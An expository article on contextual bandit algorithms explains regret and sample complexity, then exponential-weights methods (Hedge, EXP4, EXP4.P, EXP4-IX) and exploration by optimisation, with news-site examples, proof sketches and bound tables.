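# Exploration by optimisation: learning over a policy class with regret that grows with the logarithm of its size

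## What problem is the learner solving, and how is it judged?

A contextual bandit is a machine learning problem in which an algorithm, the learner, repeatedly chooses one of a fixed number of actions. Before each choice it receives some information about the situation, and afterwards it finds out how well the chosen action did, but nothing about the other actions. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler sees the payout only of the machine they play. Exploration by optimisation (ExO) is a way of building algorithms for such problems, which Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, credit to papers by Lattimore, Szepesvári, György, Foster and others from 2020 to 2022. It extends an older method, exponential weights, which keeps a running score for every candidate rule for choosing actions.

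A news site has ten articles and room for one at the top of its front page. Visitors arrive one at a time. The site has some facts about each visitor, such as their country, their device, the hour and whether they have visited before, and it must pick an article to show them. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives this as a standard application, along with choosing advertisements, products and page layouts.

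In general there are T rounds and A actions, and round t goes as follows.

1. The learner receives a context x_t, the information available before it acts.
2. It picks an action a_t, possibly at random.
3. It observes the reward r_t(a_t), a number between 0 and 1.

We can imagine that every action has a reward in every round, since the visitor either would or would not have clicked on each of the ten articles. The learner observes only the reward for the article it shows, which is called bandit feedback. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, contrasts this with investing in the stock market, where the next day's prices reveal how every stock did, including those the investor did not buy. A doctor also gets bandit feedback, an example that Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use throughout *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. The doctor never observes what the other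 treatments would have done for this patient, so the choice of treatment also determines what data the doctor can learn from.

This problem is simpler than full reinforcement learning because the learner's actions do not affect which contexts come next. Showing a visitor the wrong article loses a click, but it does not change who visits afterwards.

### Policies, and how many there are

Learning the best article separately for each kind of visitor works well only when there are few kinds, because nothing the site learns about one kind carries over to another. With n possible contexts, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* bounds the total shortfall in reward at order √(A·n·T·log T). That is fine for five kinds of visitor, but twenty yes-or-no facts about a visitor make 2^20 contexts, a little over a million. After a million visits, a typical profile has turned up once or not at all. The bound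 then exceeds T, which makes it useless, since the site can't lose more than T clicks in T rounds.

We compare the learner with a limited set of rules. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every context, such as "sports for phones, politics for everyone else". The policy class Π is a set of policies fixed in advance, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. The learner's task is to do nearly as well as the best policy in Π, and it is not penalised for missing any better rule outside Π. A larger class sets a higher standard but gives the learner more policies to tell apart.

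Classes get large very quickly. A policy has to name one of A actions for the first context, one of A for the second, and so on, and these choices are free of one another, so with n contexts there are

A × A × … × A = A^n

policies. Ten articles and three contexts make 1,000 policies. Ten articles and twenty contexts make 10^20. For the million-odd profiles above, the number of policies itself has more than a million digits. At the other extreme sits the class of policies that ignore the context and always show the same article, which has only A members. Jamieson and Jain (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, use these two classes to make a point that is easy to miss. A learner that ignores contexts has a much smaller regret bound than one that learns each context separately, but the two bounds measure the shortfall against different rivals, and the best single article is a far weaker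 rival than the best article for each visitor.

Useful classes lie in between, and even those that model readers simply are large. Suppose each policy uses two of the twenty yes-or-no facts and assigns an article to each of the four combinations of answers. There are 190 pairs of facts and 10,000 ways to assign the articles, which gives about 1.9 million rules. The number of distinct policies is slightly smaller because some rules coincide.

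### Regret and sample complexity

There are two common ways to judge a learner. Regret is the total reward of the best policy in Π minus the learner's total reward:

Regret = max over π in Π of Σ r_t(π(x_t)) − Σ r_t(a_t),

where both sums run over the rounds t = 1, …, T. If the best policy would have brought 80,000 clicks from a million visitors and the site got 76,500, its regret is 3,500, or 0.0035 per visitor. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than T has a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. The site cannot compute this number for itself, by the way. The first sum contains rewards of articles it did not show, which is why the subject relies on proofs about regret rather than on measurements of it.

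When rewards are random, "best policy" can mean either the policy that happened to do best in this run or the policy with the highest average reward. Seldin shows the difference with a case in which every action is a fair coin flip, so all learners have the same expected reward. The expected regret against the action with the highest average is zero. Against the luckiest of K actions it is roughly √(½·T·ln K) for large K, because that action is picked after the results are known. With ten articles and a million visitors, the difference is several hundred clicks, all due to luck. Regret against the highest average is called pseudo-regret, and it is usually the more sensible measure when the data are random.

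Sample complexity depends only on the policy the learner outputs after T rounds, not on the rewards it loses during them. Erez and colleagues count that policy as a success if its average reward on a fresh context is within ε of the best in Π. The sample complexity is the smallest number of rounds the learner needs to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, for given ε and δ.

A site that shows articles entirely at random for a month has very high regret for that month but may still learn an excellent policy. A learner with low regret, however, has mostly acted well, so a policy picked at random from those it used is good on average. Low regret therefore gives a bound on sample complexity, though not always the best one available. An editor running a live front page presumably cares about regret, while someone who can run a trial before launch cares about sample complexity.

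### What the guarantee assumes, and how often it holds

Any bound on either quantity depends on where the contexts and rewards come from. In the stochastic setting, each round is an independent draw from one fixed, unknown distribution, so tomorrow's visitors resemble today's. In the adversarial setting, an opponent may pick the contexts and rewards to hurt the learner as much as possible. Seldin's example is spam filtering, where spammers change their messages in response to the filter. News is arguably somewhere in the middle, since articles go stale even though nobody is trying to make the site fail. Foster and Rakhlin use one intermediate model, in which the contexts can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent, but the chance of a reward is fixed given the context and the action.

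A regret bound that holds against an adversary also holds for random data, as Jamieson and Jain note, so it is the stronger result. A learner facing an adversary must also randomise. Suppose there are two articles and the adversary can predict the learner's choice exactly. In each round the adversary gives reward 0 to the article the learner will pick and 1 to the other, so the learner earns nothing over T rounds. The rewards of the two articles add up to T, so one of them collected at least T/2, and the regret is at least T/2. Sample complexity makes sense only in the stochastic setting, because "average reward on a fresh context" requires a fixed distribution to draw the context from.

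Many regret bounds apply to the average over the randomness in the data and in the learner's choices, which can be low even if a few runs have very high regret. For example, a method whose regret is 1,000 in 99 runs out of 100 and 500,000 in the other has an average regret of only 5,990. A high-probability bound instead guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the single run the site gets stays below some level. ExO+, a version of ExO, has bounds of this kind.

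### Two inequalities

Two elementary facts about probability do much of the work in proving such bounds. The first is Markov's inequality. If X is a random quantity that is never negative, and c is a positive number, then

P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X] / c.

For the proof, let Y equal c when X ≥ c and 0 otherwise. Y is never larger than X, so its average, c·P(X ≥ c), is at most E[X]. Dividing by c gives P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X]/c. If we choose c = E[X]/δ (for a positive average), then X is less than its average divided by δ with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the form that later proofs need.

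Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee when applied directly to regret. At δ = 0.01, it turns an average regret of 5,990 into a bound of 599,000, and even that holds only if regret cannot be negative, which it can be against a limited class. The usual remedy is to apply the inequality to an exponential of the quantity. Seldin illustrates this with the probability of at least 8 heads in 10 fair coin flips. The average number of heads is 5, so Markov's inequality gives a bound of 5/8, or 0.625, while the true value is about 0.055. Let S be the number of heads, and apply the inequality to 4^S instead. Each flip multiplies 4^S by 4 or by 1, so by 2.5 on average, and the flips are independent, so the average of 4^S is 2.5^10. Getting at least 8 heads is the same event as 4^S ≥ 4^8, so the bound becomes 2.5^10 / 4^8, or about 0.146. The improvement becomes much larger with more flips. Using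 an exponential is also why δ tends to appear in good bounds as log(1/δ) rather than 1/δ.

The union bound covers the case where many things could go wrong. For any events E_1, E_2, …, E_m,

P(at least one of them happens) ≤ P(E_1) + P(E_2) + … + P(E_m).

This bound follows from Markov's inequality. Let N be the number of events that happen. The average of N is the sum on the right, and the probability that N ≥ 1 is at most that average. The proof assumes nothing about how the events are related, so the bound is useful for policies, whose estimated rewards all come from overlapping data.

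If 1,000 events each have probability 0.00005, the chance that at least one happens is at most 1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05. If the events are independent, the exact chance is about 0.0488, so the bound is only slightly too high. If they always happen together, the chance is 0.00005, and the bound is a thousand times too high.

### Why not just try every policy?

With these tools it is possible to work out what the most naive method costs. Let the site follow each policy in Π for a while, record the average number of clicks, and keep the winner. Jamieson and Jain do this calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, which comes from the exponential trick above, the average of τ independent rewards between 0 and 1 is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2τε²). To have all the averages right at once with probability 1 − δ, the union bound lets each one fail with probability δ/|Π|. Solving for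 τ gives log(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²) rounds for each policy, and so

|Π| · log(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²) rounds in total.

With 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 (one click per hundred visitors), each policy may fail with probability 0.00005, as in the example above. Each policy then needs about 53,000 visitors, so the whole class needs about 53 million. With a million policies, the class needs about 88 billion. Nearly all of this growth comes from the factor |Π| in front of the logarithm, and it makes the method impractical.

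That factor is there because the method uses each visitor to test one policy. But suppose a visitor with context x is shown article 7 and clicks. The click is evidence about every policy that would have shown article 7 to x, whichever policy was nominally being followed. So let the site pick articles uniformly at random and keep a single log. Afterwards it goes through the log once for each policy π, counts the rounds in which π agrees with what the site did, and multiplies the rewards in those rounds by 10, because agreement happens only one time in ten. The resulting average is right in expectation for every policy. Jamieson and Jain show that

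4A · log(2|Π|/δ) / ε² rounds

are enough to estimate all of them to within ε simultaneously. For the 1,000 policies that is about 4.2 million visitors instead of 53 million. For a million policies it is about 7 million instead of 88 billion.

The size of the class now enters only through its logarithm. The number of actions A replaces the factor |Π| because a policy agrees with the logged action only one time in A. This is worse for very small classes. With ten articles, by these formulas, testing policies one at a time takes less data when there are fewer than 80 policies. Picking the policy with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε against the best in Π, since the estimates for the chosen policy and the best one can each be off by ε.

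This is already a respectable answer to the sample-complexity question, but its regret is poor because the site has shown random articles to several million visitors, including articles that were plainly failing early on. If the site explores at random for the best possible length of time and then commits to the winner, Jamieson and Jain's bound on the regret grows as T^(2/3). Methods that adjust their choices in every round, such as EXP4, the exponential-weights algorithm for policy classes, reduce the exponent to 1/2.

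## How do exponential weights learn which policy is best?

Suppose the news site found out, after every visit, which of the ten articles the visitor would have clicked on. It could then score every policy in Π after every round, whichever article it had shown. Hedge, an algorithm that Seldin traces to papers by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, picks a policy at random, favouring the ones that have done well. Always following the policy with the best score so far would be predictable, and an adversary could exploit that.

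The formulas are simpler with losses than with rewards. Let ℓ_t(a) = 1 − r_t(a), so that a missed click costs 1. Regret stays the same number, now written as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best policy. Let L_{t−1}(π) be the loss that π would have run up in the first t − 1 rounds. Hedge gives π the weight exp(−η·L_{t−1}(π)) and follows π with probability proportional to that weight. (Using rewards here would multiply all the weights by the same factor, which cancels.)

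The positive number η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a policy that is 10 clicks behind another has 37% of the other's weight, and one that is 100 clicks behind has less than 1/20,000 of it. A small η makes Hedge slow to reduce the weight of bad policies, while a large η lets chance differences in clicks change the weights too much. With the best choice of η, Hedge's expected regret is at most √(2T·log|Π|). For 100,000 visitors and a million policies, this bound is about 1,660 clicks.

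### EXP4

With bandit feedback the site cannot compute L_{t−1}(π), so EXP4 (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire, 2002) runs Hedge on estimates of the losses. The name stands for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation with experts", where "expert" is an older word for anything that recommends an action. Recommendations can come from many kinds of source. For example, *Importance Sampling in Expensive Finite-Sum Optimization via Contextual Bandit Methods* (Menickelly, 2026) uses EXP4 to decide which compute-intensive simulations to rerun, and the advice may come from simulations that need less compute or from a human specialist.

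Seldin gives the later, simplified version below. Every policy starts with an estimated total loss L̂_0(π) = 0. Each round t then has five steps.

1. Receive the context x_t. Give each policy the weight exp(−η·L̂_{t−1}(π)), and divide by the total weight to get its share s_t(π).
2. Form the action distribution. The probability w_t(a) is the sum of the shares of all policies with π(x_t) = a.
3. Draw the action a_t from w_t and observe its reward, and hence its loss ℓ_t(a_t).
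4. Estimate the loss of every action. For the action played, ℓ̂_t(a_t) = ℓ_t(a_t)/w_t(a_t). For all others, the estimate is 0.
5. Update every policy: L̂_t(π) = L̂_{t−1}(π) + ℓ̂_t(π(x_t)).

Step 4 is importance weighting. The learner plays action a with probability w_t(a), and the estimate is ℓ_t(a)/w_t(a) when it does and zero otherwise, so the estimate's average is ℓ_t(a). Step 5 uses each visit to evaluate every policy that agreed with the site's choice of action. This is how the single log of random choices was used, except that the probability of agreement now changes from round to round.

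If Π contains only the A policies that ignore the context, EXP4 becomes the algorithm EXP3. One could also run EXP3 on a large class by treating each policy as a separate slot machine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, point out that this gives a regret bound of order √(T·|Π|·log|Π|), whereas EXP4's bound is of order √(T·A·log|Π|).

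This example shows one update with three policies and two articles, sports and politics. It uses η = 0.2, which is far larger than is sensible, to make the change visible. All three policies start with weight 1. For the first visitor, π₁ and π₂ choose sports and π₃ chooses politics, so the site shows sports with probability 2/3 and politics with probability 1/3. If the site draws politics and the visitor does not click, the loss is 1 and the estimated loss of politics is 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3.

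| Policy | Choice | Estimated loss | New weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | sports | 0 | 1 | 0.392 |
| π₂ | sports | 0 | 1 | 0.392 |
| π₃ | politics | 3 | e^(−0.6) = 0.549 | 0.215 |

If π₁ chooses politics for the next visitor and the other two choose sports, the site shows politics with probability 0.392 and sports with probability 0.608.

The first two policies have gained share, although nobody knows whether this visitor would have clicked on sports. Suppose the visitor would have ignored both articles. If the site had drawn sports, the estimated loss of sports would have been 1.5, and π₃ would have gained share instead. Averaged over the draw, the estimated loss is 1 for both articles (2/3 × 1.5 and 1/3 × 3), which equals the true loss. A click would have left all the weights unchanged, because the loss would have been 0.

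### The regret bound and its proof

The proof follows the total weight Z_t = Σ_π exp(−η·L̂_t(π)). Write ℓ̂_t(π) for ℓ̂_t(π(x_t)), the loss that round t adds to the score of π. In one round each policy's weight shrinks by its own factor, so

Z_t / Z_{t−1} = Σ_π s_t(π)·exp(−η·ℓ̂_t(π)).

For z ≥ 0 we have e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2, and for every y we have 1 + y ≤ e^y. Applying the first inequality to each term and the second to the whole sum, and then taking logarithms, gives

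log(Z_t / Z_{t−1}) ≤ −η·Σ_π s_t(π)·ℓ̂_t(π) + (η²/2)·Σ_π s_t(π)·ℓ̂_t(π)².

The proof uses losses because the first inequality fails for negative z. An estimated reward would enter with the opposite sign, and it can be very large.

Now add up these logarithms over all T rounds. The left-hand sides telescope, meaning that each Z_t appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only log(Z_T / Z_0) remains. We also need a lower bound on this quantity. At the start every policy has weight 1, so Z_0 = |Π|. At the end, Z_T is at least as large as any single term in it, such as the one for a comparison policy π*. Therefore

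log(Z_T / Z_0) ≥ −η·L̂_T(π*) − log|Π|.

This step produces log|Π|, and the size of the class enters the proof nowhere else. The total at the start counts all |Π| policies, while the bound on the total at the end keeps only one of them. This introduces a factor of |Π|, which becomes log|Π| after taking the logarithm.

To put the two bounds together, group the policies by the action they recommend. The shares of the policies that recommend a add up to w_t(a), and only the action played has a nonzero estimate, so Σ_π s_t(π)·ℓ̂_t(π) = w_t(a_t)·ℓ_t(a_t)/w_t(a_t) = ℓ_t(a_t). This is simply the loss the learner suffered. In the same way the squared term equals ℓ_t(a_t)²/w_t(a_t). After dividing by η,

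Σ_t ℓ_t(a_t) − L̂_T(π*) ≤ log|Π|/η + (η/2)·Σ_t ℓ_t(a_t)²/w_t(a_t).

This inequality holds in every single run. For the expected regret, average both sides over the learner's draws. The average of L̂_T(π*) is the true loss L_T(π*). The squared term is at most 1/w_t(a_t), which can be enormous when the learner happens to play an unlikely action. But the learner plays a with probability w_t(a), so the average is at most Σ_a w_t(a)·(1/w_t(a)), which is at most A. Seldin calls this step "the bandit magic". The result is

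expected regret ≤ log|Π|/η + η·A·T/2.

The first term falls as η grows and the second rises. They are equal at η = √(2·log|Π|/(A·T)), which gives

expected regret ≤ √(2·A·T·log|Π|).

With full feedback, the same argument applies to the true losses. The squared term is then at most 1 rather than A, which gives the bound for Hedge. Seeing one reward per round instead of all of them therefore multiplies the bound by √A. Choosing η this way requires knowing T in advance. One standard way to avoid this is to restart the algorithm on blocks of rounds that double in length.

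The average of L̂_T(π*) equals the true loss only if π* does not depend on the learner's draws. This condition holds when the learner's actions do not influence the contexts and rewards. Against an adversary who reacts to those actions, the best policy is itself random, and the proof bounds only the pseudo-regret. The bound is close to the best possible, since Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) show in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that log|Π| cannot be reduced below order log(|Π|/A).

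For A = 10, T = 100,000 and a million policies, the bound is about 5,260 clicks, or about 5 per hundred visitors. With a million times as many policies (10^12), the bound is only √2 times as large, about 7,430 clicks.

*Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2010) describes a simpler alternative to exponential weights that fails. The learner keeps every policy that the data have not ruled out and follows one of them at random in each round. Suppose one good policy always picks an article that gets a click, and more than 2T bad policies pick articles that never do. With probability above one half, the learner never follows the good policy in T rounds and gets no clicks.

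EXP4 does much better here. Suppose all of the roughly one million bad policies recommend article 1. At first the site shows article 1 almost every time, and each failure multiplies the weights of all the bad policies at once by about e^(−η). With η = 0.0053, their combined weight falls to that of the single good policy after log(10^6)/η rounds, or about 2,630 visitors.

### Why a good average can hide bad runs

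The trouble lies in the comparison policy. Subtract L_T(π*) from both sides of the inequality that holds in every run, and it turns into

regret against π* ≤ [L̂_T(π*) − L_T(π*)] + log|Π|/η + (η/2)·Σ_t ℓ_t(a_t)²/w_t(a_t).

The bracket is zero on average, but importance-weighted estimates have heavy tails. If an action has loss 1 and is chosen with probability 1/1,000, its estimated loss is 1,000 when it is chosen and 0 otherwise. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the variance is of order 1/w_t(a). The bracket has no factor of w_t(a) to cancel this, as the squared term did.

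An example with EXP3 shows how bad this can get. There are two articles and T = 100,000 rounds. For the first 50,000 rounds, article 1 has a loss of about ½ per round and article 2 has none. After that, article 1 has no loss and article 2 has a loss of 1 per round. Article 1 is better over the whole run, with a total loss of about 25,000 against 50,000 for article 2.

EXP3 with the recommended η correctly learns to avoid article 1 early on. After about 9,000 rounds, the probability of showing it has fallen to roughly 1 in 100,000 (an adversary can arrange this by adjusting the exact size of the loss). In about two thirds of runs, the site does not show article 1 again before the switch. It then needs about 4,400 rounds to move to article 1, and its total loss ends up about 20,000 lower than that of article 1, the better of the two articles.

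In the remaining third of runs, the site happens to show article 1 once more before the switch. The estimated loss from that one visit is ½ ÷ (1/100,000) = 50,000. Article 2's estimated loss takes the whole second half to reach a similar size, so the site keeps showing article 2 until the end, and its regret is about 25,000. The average regret over all runs is roughly −5,000, so the EXP3 bound of about 530 holds, but it is useless to a site that gets one of the bad runs.

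The same construction gives a regret of about T/4 in a fixed fraction of runs for any large T. *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Pogodin and Lattimore, 2019) proves that the variance of the regret is of order T² for a large family of algorithms that use these estimates, which is the largest order possible when losses lie between 0 and 1. Pogodin and Lattimore credit the result for EXP3 to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*. The original EXP4 takes random actions in a small share of rounds, which limits how large an estimate can get. Even so, Beygelzimer and colleagues report that its regret can be of order T^(3/4).

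### The confidence bonus of EXP4.P

A learner can protect itself by making sure that it does not underrate the best policy by much. EXP4.P, the algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues, does this with two changes. It works with rewards, and it plays a distribution q_t that differs from the one the weights propose:

q_t(a) = (1 − A·m)·w_t(a) + m, with m = √(log|Π|/(A·T)).

Every action therefore has probability at least m. In the running example m is about 0.0037, so the site shows a random article to 3.7% of its visitors.

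The second change is a bonus. After each round the algorithm multiplies the weight of π by the exponential of m/2 times

r̂_t(π(x_t)) + (1/q_t(π(x_t)))·√(log(|Π|/δ)/(A·T)),

where r̂_t is the importance-weighted reward. The factor 1/q_t bounds the variance of that estimate, so a policy gets a larger bonus when its recommendation is one the site rarely follows. With a million policies and δ = 0.01, the bonus is less than 0.01 for a policy whose article has probability one half. For a policy whose article has only the minimum probability it is about 1.15, more than a click is worth.

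With the bonuses, the scores become upper confidence bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in Π has a true total reward above its estimate plus a margin built from these bonuses. The proof establishes this for one policy at a time and then applies the union bound. A telescoping argument like the one above then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 6·√(A·T·log(|Π|/δ)).

The theorem makes two mild assumptions, that log(|Π|/δ) ≤ A·T and that the class includes a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

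Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a log of 41 million visits to the Yahoo front page from May 2009, in which articles were chosen at random. Their policies assigned an article to each of five groups of users. Each algorithm learned on some of the visits, and the policy it currently ranked highest was used on the rest. On the learning visits, EXP4.P got 1.05 times the clicks of random choice, EXP4 got 1.10 and a greedier method got 1.38. On the other visits the order was reversed, with 1.65 for EXP4.P, 1.53 for EXP4 and 1.43 for the greedier method. The extra exploration reduced clicks during learning but produced a better policy. EXP4 had been changed because it can have disastrous runs, but the test didn't measure how often these occur.

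### The biased estimates of EXP4-IX

Forced exploration is wasteful when most actions are bad, because the learner has to keep playing them. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, shows that it is unnecessary. EXP4-IX is EXP4 with one change, a small constant β in the denominator of the loss estimate:

ℓ̃_t(a_t) = ℓ_t(a_t)/(w_t(a_t) + β).

The IX stands for implicit exploration, an idea that Neu takes from a 2014 paper he wrote with Kocák, Valko and Munos. No estimate can now exceed 1/β. In the two-article example, β would be about 0.0013, and the unlucky visit would add 377 to the estimated loss of article 1 instead of 50,000. The site could recover from that in a few hundred rounds.

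The estimates are now too low on average, and most of all for actions the learner rarely plays. This has much the same effect as a bonus. Neu's proof that no policy gets a much worse score than it deserves is short, and it uses only Markov's inequality and the union bound. Fix a policy, and let ℓ be the loss of its action in some round, ℓ̂ the usual estimate and ℓ̃ the biased one. Since ℓ ≤ 1 and z/(1 + z/2) ≤ log(1 + z) for z ≥ 0,

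ℓ̃ ≤ ℓ̂/(1 + β·ℓ̂) ≤ log(1 + 2β·ℓ̂)/(2β).

Hence exp(2β·ℓ̃) ≤ 1 + 2β·ℓ̂. The average of the right-hand side is 1 + 2β·ℓ, which is at most exp(2β·ℓ). So exp(2β(ℓ̃ − ℓ)) has an average of at most 1 in each round, whatever happened before, and the product over all rounds also has an average of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, that product exceeds |Π|/δ with probability at most δ/|Π|. The union bound over the class then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

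L̃_T(π) − L_T(π) ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/(2β) for every π in Π.

This controls the bracket that caused the trouble, at the cost of a second log|Π|, which comes from the union bound. The rest of the proof is the telescoping argument, plus a small correction because the biased estimates understate the learner's own loss as well. With η = √(2·log|Π|/(A·T)) as before and β = η/2, the regret is at most

2·√(2·A·T·log|Π|) + (√(2·A·T/log|Π|) + 1)·log(2/δ)

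with probability at least 1 − δ. The leading term is exactly twice the bound on expected regret. EXP4-IX also doesn't use δ anywhere, so one run comes with the guarantee for every δ, whereas EXP4.P has to fix δ in advance.

For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, with δ = 0.01 in the last two rows, the bounds are as follows.

| Method | Feedback | Bound applies to | 10^6 policies | 10^12 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
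| Hedge | all rewards | average regret | 1,660 | 2,350 |
| EXP4 | bandit | average regret | 5,260 | 7,430 |
| EXP4.P | bandit | 99% of runs | 25,750 | 34,070 |
| EXP4-IX | bandit | 99% of runs | 12,530 | 16,300 |

Neu compared the versions without contexts in a simulation with ten actions and a million rounds. One action was worse than the rest in the first half and by far the best in the second, much like article 1 above. EXP3-IX had much lower regret than EXP3.P, which uses a bonus and forced exploration, and it adapted better than plain EXP3 to the change halfway through. The IX algorithms still played every action roughly √T times, even though they don't force exploration. Neu leaves open whether a good algorithm has to explore that much.

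Later proofs have used EXP4-IX with very large policy classes, which is possible because its bound is logarithmic in |Π|. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (Jin, 2026) studies problems in which the average reward is a linear function of an action's features. Each policy is a list of up to M corrections to a shared estimate, and each correction specifies a round, an action and a direction. The class can contain as many as (2AT + 1)^M lists, far too many to enumerate on a computer, but they contribute only the square root of M·log(2AT + 1) to the regret bound.

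## What does exploration by optimisation add to exponential weights?

EXP4.P and EXP4-IX correct EXP4 with formulas fixed in advance, whereas exploration by optimisation (ExO) computes new corrections in each round. It takes the distribution w that exponential weights propose and solves an optimisation problem to jointly choose the distribution q that the learner plays and the estimator that turns its observation into scores. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) introduced the method for problems without contexts, in which the learner competes with the best single action.

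### Losses the learner never sees

Partial monitoring is a generalisation of the bandit problem in which the learner might not observe its loss. An adversary chooses an outcome z_t for each round in advance. If the learner plays action a, it loses ℓ(a, z_t) and observes a signal Φ(a, z_t). It knows ℓ and Φ but not the outcomes. If the signal equals the loss, this is a bandit problem, and if the signal reveals the losses of all actions, it is the full-information problem that Hedge solves.

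A spam filter is a more typical case. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can deliver an email, send it to the spam folder, or ask the recipient whether it is spam. Asking incurs a fixed loss, but only asking reveals whether the filter would have been right. The paper's other example is a service that answers questions with a cheap language model and can pay for a stronger one. Serving the cheap answer never reveals whether it was correct.

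Lattimore and Szepesvári explain their method with a small game of this kind, costly matching pennies. The learner either guesses how a hidden coin has landed or takes a loss of 1/4 to look at it.

| Action | Loss if heads | Loss if tails | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | 0 | 1 | none |
| Guess tails | 1 | 0 | none |
| Look | 1/4 | 1/4 | the outcome |

Suppose exponential weights assign probability 0.5 to guessing heads, 0.4 to guessing tails and 0.1 to looking. The expected loss is 0.425 if the coin shows heads and 0.525 if it shows tails.

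This proposal is wasteful because it puts probability 0.4 on each of two opposite guesses. One of them is always wrong, so together they add 0.4 to the expected loss whatever the coin shows. Using that 0.8 of probability to look instead would add only 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. The learner would then guess heads with probability 0.1 and look with probability 0.9, and its expected loss would fall to 0.225 if the coin shows heads and 0.325 if it shows tails.

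It also learns much more. To compare the two guesses, the learner must estimate the difference between their losses, which is 1 or −1. When it looks, it can record this difference divided by the probability of looking, and otherwise it can record 0. Under the original proposal, the estimate is ±10 one time in ten, with a variance of 9. After the change, it is about ±1.11 nine times in ten, with a variance of 0.11.

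In this game, the better distribution improves both reward and exploration, whereas a learner usually has to give up some reward to explore. Lattimore and Szepesvári report that the solution of their optimisation problem never puts probability on both guesses in this game, unlike earlier algorithms for adversarial games of this type.

### The optimisation problem

An estimator g specifies a number g_b(a, σ) for every action b, given that the learner played a and saw the signal σ. After playing a, the learner adds g_b(a, σ)/q(a) to the estimated total loss of b. Importance weighting for bandits is the special case in which g_b(a, σ) is the observed loss when b = a and 0 otherwise. If the outcome is z, the average estimate for b over the learner's draw is

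ḡ_b(z) = Σ_a g_b(a, Φ(a, z)).

ExO looks for the q and g that make the sum of three terms as small as possible for the worst outcome:

η·opt_w(η) = min over q, g of max over z of [extra loss + bias + stability].

The three terms are

- extra loss = Σ_a (q(a) − w(a))·ℓ(a, z),
- bias = Σ_b w(b)·(ℓ(b, z) − ḡ_b(z)) + max over c of (ḡ_c(z) − ℓ(c, z)),
- stability = (1/η)·Σ_a q(a)·Σ_b w(b)·h(η·g_b(a, Φ(a, z))/q(a)), where h(y) = e^(−y) + y − 1.

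The extra loss is the price of playing q instead of w. In the coin game it was negative, −0.2 for either outcome.

The bias is never negative, and it is zero if every action's average estimate is off by the same amount. Exponential weights depend only on differences between scores, so a shared error does not change them. This helps in partial monitoring, where the learner can sometimes estimate the difference between two actions' losses but not either loss itself.

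The stability term penalises estimates that vary a lot. For small y, h(y) is close to y²/2, so the term is roughly η/2 times an average squared estimate. The same quantity appeared in the proof for EXP4, where importance weighting fixed its size, but ExO can reduce it by choosing q and g.

The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. Lattimore and Szepesvári found that solvers become numerically unstable when η is small, and in practice they replace h with a quadratic upper bound.

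### The regret bound

Let opt*(η) be the largest value of opt_w(η) over all proposals w. With A actions and T rounds, the theorem is

expected regret ≤ log A/η + η·T·opt*(η).

For the proof, let a* be the best single action over the whole run. In a round with outcome z, the learner's expected loss minus the loss of a* is

Σ_a (q(a) − w(a))·ℓ(a, z) + Σ_b w(b)·ℓ(b, z) − ℓ(a*, z).

The first sum is the extra loss. In the remaining terms, we replace each true loss with its average estimate. This introduces an error of at most the bias, because the bias is calculated for the worst possible action c, and a* is one of the candidates. This leaves Σ_b w(b)·ḡ_b(z) − ḡ_{a*}(z), which is the regret of the proposal measured in estimated losses.

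The telescoping argument from EXP4 bounds that regret. There the proof replaced e^(−z) by a quadratic. Keeping the exact expression instead gives, in every run, a total of at most

log A/η + (1/η)·Σ_t Σ_b w_t(b)·h(η·ŷ_t(b)),

where ŷ_t(b) is the estimate that round t adds to the score of b. Averaged over the learner's draw, the second part is the stability term. So each round contributes its extra loss, bias and stability at the actual outcome z_t. Their sum is at most its maximum over z, which ExO has made equal to η·opt_w(η). Adding up the T rounds proves the theorem.

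The theorem reduces designing an algorithm to a problem about a single round. To prove a regret bound for some type of game, it is enough to find a good enough q and g for every w, since the optimiser does at least as well. For bandits, choosing q = w with ordinary importance weighting makes the extra loss and the bias zero and the stability term at most η·A/2, so opt*(η) ≤ A/2. The best η then gives a regret bound of √(2·A·T·log A), the same as for EXP3.

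| Game | Bound on opt*(η) | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1/2 | √(2·T·log A) |
| Bandit | A/2 | √(2·A·T·log A) |
| Locally observable | 3·A³·S² | 2·A^(3/2)·S·√(3·T·log A) |
| Globally observable | C/√η | 3·(C·T/2)^(2/3)·(log A)^(1/3) |

S is the largest number of different signals any one action can produce, and C is a constant that depends on the game and can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. The last two rows hold only for small enough η and exclude "degenerate" games, in which some action is optimal only where others tie with it.

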